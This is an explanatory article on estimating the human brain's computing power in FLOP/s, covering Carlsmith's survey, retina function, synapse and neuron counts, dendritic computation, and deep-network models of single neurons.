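# Estimating the brain's computing power from the function of its tissue: neuron counts, neuron complexity and the retina

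## The question and the biology it rests on

Researchers have long made rough estimates of the human brain's computing power to find out how many operations per second would be enough for a machine to do what a brain does, given the right software. The roboticist Moravec (1998) used such an estimate in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* to judge how far the computers of his day fell short of a brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Carlsmith (2020) surveyed the different kinds of estimates after talking to more than 30 experts, and warned that the science is far from settled.

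Estimating the computing power needed to match a brain requires first defining what a brain does. Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it, and reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, writing a review as good as the average referee's. On this definition, a machine matches the brain if it turns the same inputs into equally good outputs in the same time. It doesn't have to work like a brain internally, and the estimate doesn't consider whether it would be conscious.

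### Enough, the least possible, and the cost of a copy

"The brain's computing power" can mean an amount of computing that would be enough to do the brain's tasks, the smallest such amount, or the amount needed to simulate the brain faithfully.

Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain why a sufficient amount of computing may not be the minimum. If the only bridge you know of across the local river is made of 100,000 bricks, you can conclude that 100,000 are enough, but not that 50,000 are too few, because you haven't worked out the limits of bridge-building. Likewise, a sound measurement of the brain's computing would give an amount sufficient for everything a human brain can do, but a better design might need much less. Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and take up most of its resources. Carlsmith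 did not investigate this claim, but if it is right, evidence about the brain also bears on the minimum.

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation must reproduce. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) considered scanning a particular brain and running a software model that behaves as the original would. They estimated that this would take about 10¹⁵ operations per second for a model that lumps neurons into populations, 10¹⁸ for a network of individual neurons, 10²² for a model of the electrical activity along each cell's branches, and 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. These estimates span 28 orders of magnitude for the same brain doing the same things. Performing the brain's tasks need not require the higher figures. Sandberg and Bostrom draw a comparison with a program that emulates an old computer, which reproduces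 what the processor does to the bits in memory but leaves out the electronics. A simulation that captures everything relevant to the brain's tasks uses enough computing power to perform them, but may use far more than necessary.

Calling a computer "equivalent" to the brain obscures all this. Carlsmith points out that if the old bridge were steel, it would make little sense to ask how many bricks it is equivalent to until someone said what the bricks had to achieve.

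All these quantities concern running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. For example, ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, which most authors round to 100 billion, and about as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching input fibres called dendrites, and one long output fibre, the axon, which splits at its far end and contacts other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's signal affects another. Carlsmith uses a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or roughly a thousand to ten thousand per neuron on average.

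Neurons send signals using brief jumps in voltage called spikes. Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of charged particles different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles rush in, and the neuron spikes. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, where it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the receiving cell, and raise or lower its voltage.

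Modellers usually represent the size of that last effect as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, over periods from a fraction of a second to years, and many neuroscientists regard these changes as the main way the brain learns.

The simplest models treat the receiving cell as a point neuron, which has no spatial structure and combines all its inputs in one place to produce an output. In real neurons, inputs arrive at different spots along the dendrites and can interact there before anything reaches the cell body. Neuroscientists call this dendritic computation and disagree about how much of it a model has to include. Cells also communicate in ways other than spikes and synapses. Some neurons exchange current directly through physical connections, some release chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of cells, and non-neuronal cells called glia, long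 thought to do mostly maintenance, may also take part in processing.

### Operations per second

These estimates usually count floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Carlsmith assumes only that some number of FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, however the brain itself works.

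Moravec used an older measure, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is any elementary step in a program, such as adding two numbers, fetching one from memory or jumping to another line. In the historical data that Sandberg and Bostrom analysed, FLOP/s grew roughly as MIPS to the power 0.89, so a machine with a million times the MIPS of another would have only about 220,000 times the FLOP/s. The ratio between the two measures also varied by a factor of at least 100 from one computer to the next. The common shortcut of equating one MIPS with a million FLOP/s can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more. That error is tolerable only because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by much larger factors.

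Neither measure covers memory or communication. Even a fast processor sits idle if it cannot hold the data it needs or fetch it in time. Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses but did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, his cluster of 27 processors needed about seven weeks to simulate one second. Carlsmith sets such problems aside by assuming that memory and bandwidth are adequate, so his figures do not settle whether any particular computer could match a brain, even if it has enough FLOP/s.

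### The retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, where the lens projects an image. Moravec describes it as a convenient part of the brain to study because it lies at the edge of the nervous system and has a comparatively simple function. Its neurons fall into five classes, and Gollisch and Meister (2010) note that each class contains several types.

The retina's cell bodies form three layers, with two layers of synapses between them. According to the review *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina*, light has to cross the output cells and the intermediate layers before it reaches the cells that detect it. The neural signal then travels in the opposite direction.

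Vision begins in the retina's photoreceptors, which turn light into electrical and chemical signals. *Variability in Retinal Neuron Populations and Associated Variations in Mass Transport Systems* (Zouache, 2022) puts their number at about 100 million. About 95 per cent are rods, which work in dim light. The rest are cones, which are about a hundred times less sensitive to light and serve colour vision and fine detail in bright light.

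In the first layer of synapses, the photoreceptors connect to horizontal cells and bipolar cells. Horizontal cells spread sideways and feed inhibition back to the photoreceptors, accentuating the differences between neighbouring points of the image. Bipolar cells carry the signal inward. There are at least twelve types, only one of which connects to rods. According to another review, *The Retina*, bipolar cells also divide into ON cells, which respond when the light gets brighter, and OFF cells, which respond when it gets dimmer, as a first step in encoding how much light the photoreceptors receive.

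The bipolar cells pass their signals to the ganglion cells in the second layer of synapses, where amacrine cells, most of them inhibitory, modify the signals. The ganglion cells carry the retina's output. Each eye has about a million of them, of around 20 types, and their axons form the optic nerve. About one ganglion cell in a hundred is itself sensitive to light and helps control the pupil and the daily rhythm of sleep and waking.

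Moravec gives a round figure of 100 million neurons for the whole retina. This is slightly low, since there are about 100 million photoreceptors alone and the other classes of neuron add tens of millions. The retina has about a hundred photoreceptors for every fibre of the optic nerve. In bright light, when vision relies mostly on the five million or so cones, the ratio is closer to five to one.

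Published figures for the retina's size disagree more seriously. Moravec gives an area of less than a square centimetre and a thickness of half a millimetre. Carlsmith cites an area of 25 square centimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres, which makes the volume at least eight times as large. Estimates that scale up from the retina by volume will differ by the same factor depending on which figures they use.

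The ganglion cells send a processed version of the image down the optic nerve. Each cell responds to light in one small patch of the scene, its receptive field. In a common arrangement, known as centre-surround, light in the middle of the patch makes the cell fire faster and light in the ring around it makes the cell fire more slowly. Other cells respond in the opposite way.

In an invented example, a cell's receptive field is a three-by-three grid of squares, and the light on each square is either 0 (dark) or 10 (bright). The cell fires 30 spikes per second at rest. Its actual rate is 30 plus eight times the light on the central square, minus the total light on the eight squares around it.

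| Light on the grid | Centre adds | Surround subtracts | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dark | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Bright spot on the central square only | 80 | 0 | 110 |
| All bright | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Left and middle columns bright | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Left column only bright | 0 | 30 | 0 |

A bright spot on a dark ground nearly quadruples the firing rate. Lighting the whole field delivers nine times as much light but leaves the rate the same as in darkness. In the last two rows, the border of a bright area falls on either side of the central square, and the cell's rate rises in one case and drops to zero in the other. Real cells do not balance so exactly. The teaching text *Information Processing in the Retina* claims only that uniform light is less effective at driving a ganglion cell than a well-placed spot, or a line or edge through the centre. But a real cell's output still depends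 mainly on contrast. A cell that compares the light now with the light a moment ago detects change and movement using similar arithmetic.

### Pricing the parts or pricing the job

There are two main ways to estimate the brain's FLOP/s from this biology. Carlsmith calls them the mechanistic method and the functional method, at the suggestion of his adviser Dario Amodei.

In the mechanistic method, an estimator chooses a model of the neuron and the synapse, works out how many FLOP/s it takes to simulate each one, and adds up the total for the whole brain. The estimator doesn't need to know what any given circuit is for, but does have to decide how much of the cell's inner workings the model must include.

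The functional method prices a job. It starts from a functional unit, a piece of nervous tissue whose job one can state in terms of inputs and outputs, and asks how many FLOP/s a program needs to do that job. In the invented example above, the job of one ganglion cell for one image takes one multiplication, one addition and eight subtractions, 10 FLOP in all, and the number of cells that produced the result in the eye does not enter into it. The estimator then scales up:

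FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s for the unit × *s* × *k*

The scaling factor, *s*, is how many times larger the brain is than the functional unit, measured by volume, mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. The density ratio, *k*, is the computation needed per unit of tissue in the rest of the brain divided by the same figure for the functional unit. Leaving *k* out of an estimate is equivalent to setting it to 1.

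The retina is the usual unit because there are few alternatives. Outside the sensory and motor periphery, neuroscientists mostly do not know what a given circuit does. Knowing a circuit's parts does not necessarily reveal its function, either. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, where they could observe and manipulate every element. They found interesting structure in the data but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

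A wiring diagram has not been enough to reproduce behaviour so far. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions. He found that, with so little settled, experts' views depended a good deal on where they placed the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that had enjoyed some success and wanted evidence that the brain's tasks require anything more, while those who started from the full biophysics of the cell wanted evidence that a modeller could safely leave any of it out.

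## Estimates that count neurons and synapses

The mechanistic method starts from quantities researchers can measure. Anatomists can count the neurons in a dead brain and the synapses in a thin slice of one. Physiologists can record spikes from living cells, and the brain's energy supply limits the number of spikes. The method also covers the whole brain, including the many regions whose function is still unknown.

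The estimator also doesn't have to model everything that happens inside a cell. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a neuron can affect a task only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones can therefore replace the neuron in the task, and enough such models will do what the brain does. The estimator can leave out most of the chemistry that keeps the cell alive, just as a program can emulate an old computer without simulating its electronics. The estimator then needs to know how many signals there are and how much arithmetic each one takes.

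### From spikes to FLOP/s

Most estimates of this kind start with a spike arriving at a synapse:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith gives each quantity a low and a high value.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **Product (FLOP/s)** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

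Synapses are harder to count than neurons because they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, are visible only with an electron microscope, and start to decay soon after death. Researchers often estimate the total by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a paper on how much storage a map of the brain's synapses would need, then halves the result because two neurons share each synapse. Halving is correct only if the average includes both the synapses where a neuron receives signals and those where it sends them. Carlsmith doesn't halve his totals, but a factor of two is small compared with the tenfold range he allows.

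Older estimates assumed much higher firing rates than recent ones, in several cases 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but recordings from living animals mostly show average rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Carlsmith gives most weight to a 2003 calculation by Lennie, based on the energy each spike uses. Lennie arrived at an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and 0.94 when he chose assumptions that gave each spike a low energy use. At 1.8 spikes per second the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. Recordings may also overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings can miss them.

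The low estimate of one FLOP per spike assumes the simplest account of a synapse. A spike either happens or doesn't, so there is nothing to multiply, and the program only adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. The addition doesn't need much precision either. One of the studies Carlsmith cites found that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, compared with the 32-bit numbers of a standard FLOP.

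In a real synapse, the effect of a spike rises and fades as channels in the membrane open and close. In 2010, Sarpeshkar, an engineer who builds circuits modelled on biology, allowed 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith's high value of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's figure and leaves some room for other complications, such as the randomness with which synapses release neurotransmitter.

The formula counts no FLOP for a synapse when no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With a thousand steps per second, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update. Carlsmith treats updating idle synapses as an engineering problem, since a program can in principle skip them, and a large simulation published in 2009 did so. If he is wrong, his range is too low by a few orders of magnitude.

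### The cost of deciding when to fire

So far the formula covers only the effect of each spike on the receiving neuron. A simulation must also calculate when that neuron fires. These calculations can be as numerous as those for spikes, even though there are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron. Spikes arrive at a synapse once a second or less, while a simulation may recompute the state of each neuron a thousand times a second or more.

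The computing power required then depends on the neuron model. The simplest model here is the threshold unit common in artificial neural networks. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is above zero, or zero otherwise. The output represents a firing rate, not individual spikes.

Izhikevich's 2003 model does produce spikes, using two equations whose only nonlinear term is the square of the voltage. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, from the 1950s, is closer to the biology. Its differential equations describe how the membrane's channels let different charged particles through as the voltage changes. All three models treat the cell as a point neuron. Carlsmith takes the figures for how much computation the two spiking models need from Izhikevich and did not check them himself.

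| Model | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1,200,000 | about 10¹⁷ |

The number of neurons is the same in every row, but the totals differ by a factor of 10,000. More elaborate neuron models give higher totals, up to 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain if each neuron is simulated by a deep network trained to imitate a detailed neuron model.

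Much of the difference comes from how often the program does the calculation. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over many time steps and then work out all its spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar counts 1,200 FLOP, the amount needed to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond, only for each spike the neuron fires. At one spike per second, 10¹¹ neurons would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a thousandth of the figure in the table. But some simulations of large networks need steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond to reproduce how the neurons synchronise, even with very simple neuron models.

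Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than the brain's tasks require, so he uses 10¹⁷ as his high figure for firing decisions and 10¹³ as his low one. One reason is that simpler models have predicted real spikes fairly well. Gerstner and Naud reported in 2009 that a threshold model predicted 90.5 per cent of the spiking activity of a cell in the relay between the eye and the cortex. Another simple model, tested on cells in a dish, predicted about 60 per cent of the spikes of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory type in the cortex, and 82 per cent of an inhibitory neuron's.

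The tests in a dish are weaker evidence than they look, partly because experimenters often inject current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. It is also hard to say how much a given percentage matters when nobody knows what the neuron contributes to. Carlsmith compares such a neuron model to one that predicts the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of a conversation but couldn't produce a meaningful sentence.

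### Learning, other signals and Carlsmith's verdict

A machine that matches the brain must also be able to learn. The computation this takes depends on how the brain changes its synapses, and neuroscientists have no agreed theory of that. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the spikes of the cells on either side of it, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. The method used to train most artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several internal variables changing at different speeds, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Carlsmith therefore allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same as for transmitting the spike, though he regards this as one of the largest uncertainties in the method. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, suggested that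 the brain might also be adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. An estimate based on channels would be higher.

Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other signals add much to the total. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so they would at most double it if each took as much computation to model as a neuron. One study also estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent of a neuron's energy. The electric fields that neurons create seem to shift a neighbouring neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron typically needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire.

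His argument is weaker for the direct electrical connections between neurons. These are rarer than chemical synapses, but a simulation might have to update them at every time step. He relies mainly on his impression that experts consider them minor.

Carlsmith therefore finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough for everything the brain does. After considering other methods too, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 per cent. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

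### Are there 86 billion neurons?

For years neuroscientists repeated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, although nobody could cite a study that had counted them. The figure of 86 billion comes from a 2009 paper by Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group, which used a new counting method. According to Darwinian Conservatism's *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a blog post on the dispute that followed, the researchers cut the brain into regions and dissolve the cell membranes with detergent, leaving the nuclei evenly mixed in a liquid. They stain all the nuclei blue, then add a red label that binds to a protein in the nuclei of neurons. Counting a sample under the microscope gives both the number of cells and the share that are neurons. The older method, extrapolating from thin slices, works poorly in a whole brain because neuron density varies so much from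 place to place.

The mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, a short essay in the journal *Brain*, pointed out that the 2009 figure rests on the brains of four men. From the published average and range he reconstructed the four counts as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. The average is 86.1 billion and the standard deviation 8.1 billion. With so few brains, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average is wide:

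86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion

The factor 3.182 is the statistical allowance for having only four data points. The interval runs from about 73 to 99 billion.

The only other whole-brain count Goriely found used the same method on five elderly women without dementia. It gave 62 to 72 billion neurons, averaging 67 billion, with a confidence interval of about 61 to 73 billion. He could not explain the gap between the two studies. The men's brains were heavier on average, but weight did not predict neuron count among the women. The lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. The method may also miss some neurons, since not every type carries the protein the label detects.

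Two replies appeared in *Brain* in 2025. Roberto Lent, whose group had counted the women's neurons, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He stressed the difficulty of such research on human brains after death and recommended caution in using the numbers. Christopher von Bartheld, as Darwinian Conservatism reports, granted that no two brains are alike but held that rough figures and ranges are still justified.

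Goriely is right that four brains are too few to justify a figure as exact as 86.1 billion. But the dispute hardly matters for an estimate of computing power. His combined range runs from 61 to 99 billion, a factor of 1.6, while the choice among the three neuron models above changes the estimate by a factor of 10,000.

### The cerebellum

The distribution of neurons is a bigger problem for the method. About 80 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with about 10 per cent of its mass. Agrawal (2025), in a post quoting a review of 150 years of cell counting, puts 50 to 70 billion neurons in the cerebellum, which has about 10 per cent of the brain's volume, and 10 to 20 billion in the cerebral cortex, which has more than 80 per cent. The usual share of 80 per cent corresponds to the top of the cerebellum's range. It also fits the figure for the cortex in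 *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review article, which is 16 billion neurons, or 19 per cent of the total. The cortical figure is rough, as three studies cited in the review found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

The cerebellum does four fifths of the brain's computing if every neuron does the same amount, but a tenth if every gram of tissue does the same amount. The first assumption implies that a gram of cerebellum does about 36 times as much computing as a gram of the rest of the brain. At least one of these assumptions must be badly wrong.

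The counting formula uses synapses, so it can give more weight to neurons that have more of them. But an estimator who multiplies the brain's total number of neurons by one average synapse count assumes that a typical cerebellar neuron has as many synapses as a typical cortical one. Similarly, Carlsmith uses a firing rate for the whole brain that is based largely on Lennie's energy calculation for the cortex, which has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons.

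Elephants show how misleading a brain's total neuron count can be. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average. The cerebellum held 251 billion of them, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, fewer than in the human cortex alone. The researchers suggest that the enormous cerebellum may be related to sensing and movement. An elephant's brain might do more computing than a person's if controlling its body takes that much, but we could then learn little from the total about the computing needed to review a scientific paper.

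Comparisons within a species don't show a simple link between neurons and ability either. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, a paper on the evolution of vertebrate brains, cites evidence that guppies bred for larger brains perform better, but reports that a study of laboratory mice found no such effect. Indirect measures of neuron number provide some evidence of a moderate effect in humans, though it differs markedly between the sexes. These findings undercut the idea that neurons are interchangeable units of computing power, but they don't refute the counting method, which doesn't imply anything about which brain performs best.

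Neurons also differ between species. *Of mice and men* reports about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in the human temporal cortex and 137,600 in the mouse temporal cortex. Inhibitory neurons with local dendrites make up 30 per cent of the human cells and 12 per cent of the mouse cells, and the human pyramidal cells in the study have many more dendritic branches than the mouse ones. An estimate of computing power per neuron or per cubic millimetre based on mouse tissue may therefore be wrong for human tissue.

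### Counts in recent papers

Counting is the most common way of estimating the brain's computing power, according to Carlsmith, and most published versions multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate. In 1989 Ralph Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second and got 10¹⁶ operations per second. In 2017 Max Tegmark multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections and one firing per second and got 10¹⁵. The estimates of this kind in Carlsmith's survey range from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, in units that aren't strictly comparable, and he found that they differ mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate they assume. Because the estimates share a method, their rough agreement is poor evidence that the method works.

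Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses the brain as a unit for measuring how much machine computing a civilisation's energy could support. Sharma takes a value of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for one brain, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, from earlier literature that counts synaptic events as operations. At the efficiency Sharma assumes for computers in 2026, all the energy humanity now uses would support 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or two billion brains. With Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain, the same energy would support between 200 million and two trillion brains. Sharma calls the unit a deliberately rough yardstick and does not claim that 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind.

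*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, forecasts how many AI systems with mind-like traits there will be. Earlier attempts relied on numbers of basic operations, which avoids having to say where one system ends and another begins. But Shiller notes that this approach requires some idea of what the numbers mean, and mainly counts individual systems instead.

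Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, also model the brain's parts but get a much higher figure, 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They simulated small groups of neurons, some with only five or ten cells, arranged on the surface of a sphere, and found that many settled into long, repeating patterns of activity. They base their estimate on their proposal that the brain stores and processes information in such patterns.

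In support, Ma and Guo calculate that a brain with this capacity running on 20 watts would be 79 per cent energy efficient, relative to the physical minimum for processing information. But a physical limit can only rule out estimates that are too high. This one also allows every smaller estimate, including the earlier ones that they say are three orders of magnitude below theirs.

Sharma is more open about the uncertainty, allowing at least one order of magnitude in either direction, but even that range is probably too narrow. Sharma says the estimates vary because researchers include different processes. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, 10¹⁵, while adding the processing in dendrites and then the slower effects of neuromodulators and glia is said to raise the figure by orders of magnitude. But Carlsmith's inputs give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ such spikes per second, so at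 one FLOP per spike, Sharma's lowest value is Carlsmith's highest. Sharma also cites Sandberg and Bostrom for the range, but their estimate of 10¹⁸ for a network of individual neurons is ten times Sharma's upper limit.

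## The claim that each neuron is a complex computer

Many neuroscientists who study dendrites think the point neurons used in most counting estimates are much too simple. In their view, the processing in a neuron's branches makes it more like a small network than a single unit, so an estimate that treats it as computing one sum is far too low. Idan Segev of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, quoted in Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons*, calls a human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device". The article then suggests multiplying that by the brain's 86 billion neurons.

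There is good evidence that a neuron's behaviour is complicated. The evidence that reproducing that behaviour takes a lot of arithmetic is weaker, and has weakened further since the best-known study appeared in 2021.

### Processing in the dendrites

According to Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*, Bartlett Mel and his colleagues found that dendrites produce local spikes, with thresholds separate from that of the whole cell. One set of recordings from living animals, which Carlsmith cites, showed five to ten times as many spikes in dendrites as in cell bodies. Energy is scarce in the brain, so if the recordings are right, dendritic spikes probably do something useful.

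Much of the interaction between inputs depends on the NMDA receptor, one of the two main receptor types at excitatory synapses. The other, the AMPA receptor, lets in current whenever neurotransmitter binds to it, and the current fades within a few milliseconds. An NMDA receptor passes little current unless the voltage around it is already raised, but its current lasts for tens of milliseconds. A lone spike arriving on a quiet stretch of dendrite therefore produces little NMDA current. When spikes reach several neighbouring synapses at about the same time, each raises the voltage for the others. More NMDA current flows, which raises the voltage further, and the branch can produce a local spike much larger than the sum of the responses to each input alone.

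As a made-up example, suppose that five active synapses on five different branches raise the voltage at the cell body by 5 units, while five on one branch raise it by 15. A point neuron model gives the same result for both, since it receives five inputs each time. A more accurate model has to track where on the dendritic tree each input arrived and how long ago. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), a review, compares dendrites rich in NMDA receptors to AND gates, which are circuits that switch on only when all their inputs are on, and to filters that respond to timing.

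### A deep network trained to imitate one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure this complexity by finding out how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate a neuron. The neuron they imitated was a detailed computer simulation, not a living cell. It represented a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a type of large neuron deep in the cortex, from the part of a rat's brain that handles touch. The simulation followed the cell's reconstructed branches and included 12 kinds of ion channel. (The NeuroAI review describes the cell as human, which is a mistake.)

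The researchers sent random spikes into the simulated cell through 1,278 synapses and recorded its response. They then trained networks on these records to predict, for every millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would spike.

They first tried the method on a simple point neuron with 100 synapses, which a network with a single hidden unit matched almost perfectly. The layer 5 cell was much harder to match, and ordinary networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, failed. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels succeeded. Each layer in this kind of network combines signals from a sliding window of recent milliseconds. The journal version (2021), published under the same title, gives a range of five to eight layers. Most of the successful networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's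 *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*. Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough.

The researchers scored spike prediction by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.9911 and also explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage. But because spikes are so rare, a network with a high AUC can still predict many false ones. In a cell that fires once a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent per millisecond produces about two false spikes for every real one.

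When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well, with an AUC of 0.9913. The cell still had all its branches and its other channels, so most of the difficulty of matching it came from the NMDA receptors. Without them, the network gave almost no weight to synapses on the dendrites furthest from the cell body. The researchers also simulated one branch of a mouse neuron with nine NMDA synapses, and four hidden units were enough to match it. One unit responded most when the synapses were active in order from the tip of the branch inwards.

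The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay warned in Quanta Magazine that this work compares one model with another. Nobody can yet record all the inputs and outputs of a real neuron, which might be more complex than the simulation.

### From one neuron to 10²¹ FLOP/s

Carlsmith worked out how much computing the seven-layer network needs. For each millisecond of the neuron's activity, it has to do this many multiplications, each followed by an addition:

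first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels ≈ 5.7 million

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

The total is about 9 million multiply-adds per millisecond, which he rounds to 10 million. That is 10¹⁰ multiply-adds per second for each neuron, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, since each multiply-add is two operations. For 10¹¹ neurons, it comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

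This calculation assumes that every neuron in the brain needs as much computation as a large pyramidal cell, although only about 16 billion neurons are in the cortex. Counting only those gives 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith called the study interesting evidence for very high estimates, but not strong evidence on its own. It was new and unpublished when he wrote, and it required very precise predictions of both spikes and voltage.

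Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, about what one gets by treating each neuron as a deep network. They use this figure to forecast when AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimate that the hardware of 2023 was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and would improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years. Allowing for a wide range of possible requirements, they give a 16 per cent chance that such an AI will cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043. Multiplying this by their probabilities for nine other conditions gives a 0.4 per cent chance of transformative AGI by that year.

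The hardware gap depends on the estimate for the brain. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s instead of 10²⁰, the gap of five orders of magnitude disappears. If the cost condition were certain to hold and the other nine probabilities stayed the same, the overall probability would be 2.5 per cent. So the claim of less than 1 per cent depends on a high estimate of the brain's computing power, but most of the pessimism comes from the other nine probabilities.

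### A much smaller model of the same cell

The seven-layer network shows only that 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s is enough to model the neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues called their result an upper bound because training may have missed a much smaller network and they had tried only two kinds of network. They published their data so that others could look for a smaller one.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a much smaller model, called ELM. A convolutional network has no memory, so at every millisecond it must process a long record of past input. ELM instead has memory units whose values decay at different rates, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer updates these units using their current values and the new input. With 20 memory units and 53,000 parameters (adjustable numbers),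 ELM reached the standard of 0.991 AUC, for which the convolutional network had needed about 10 million parameters.

A second version, Branch-ELM, adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite and passes only the totals to the small network. One Branch-ELM with 45 branches and 15 memory units scored above 0.9915 with just 5,329 parameters.

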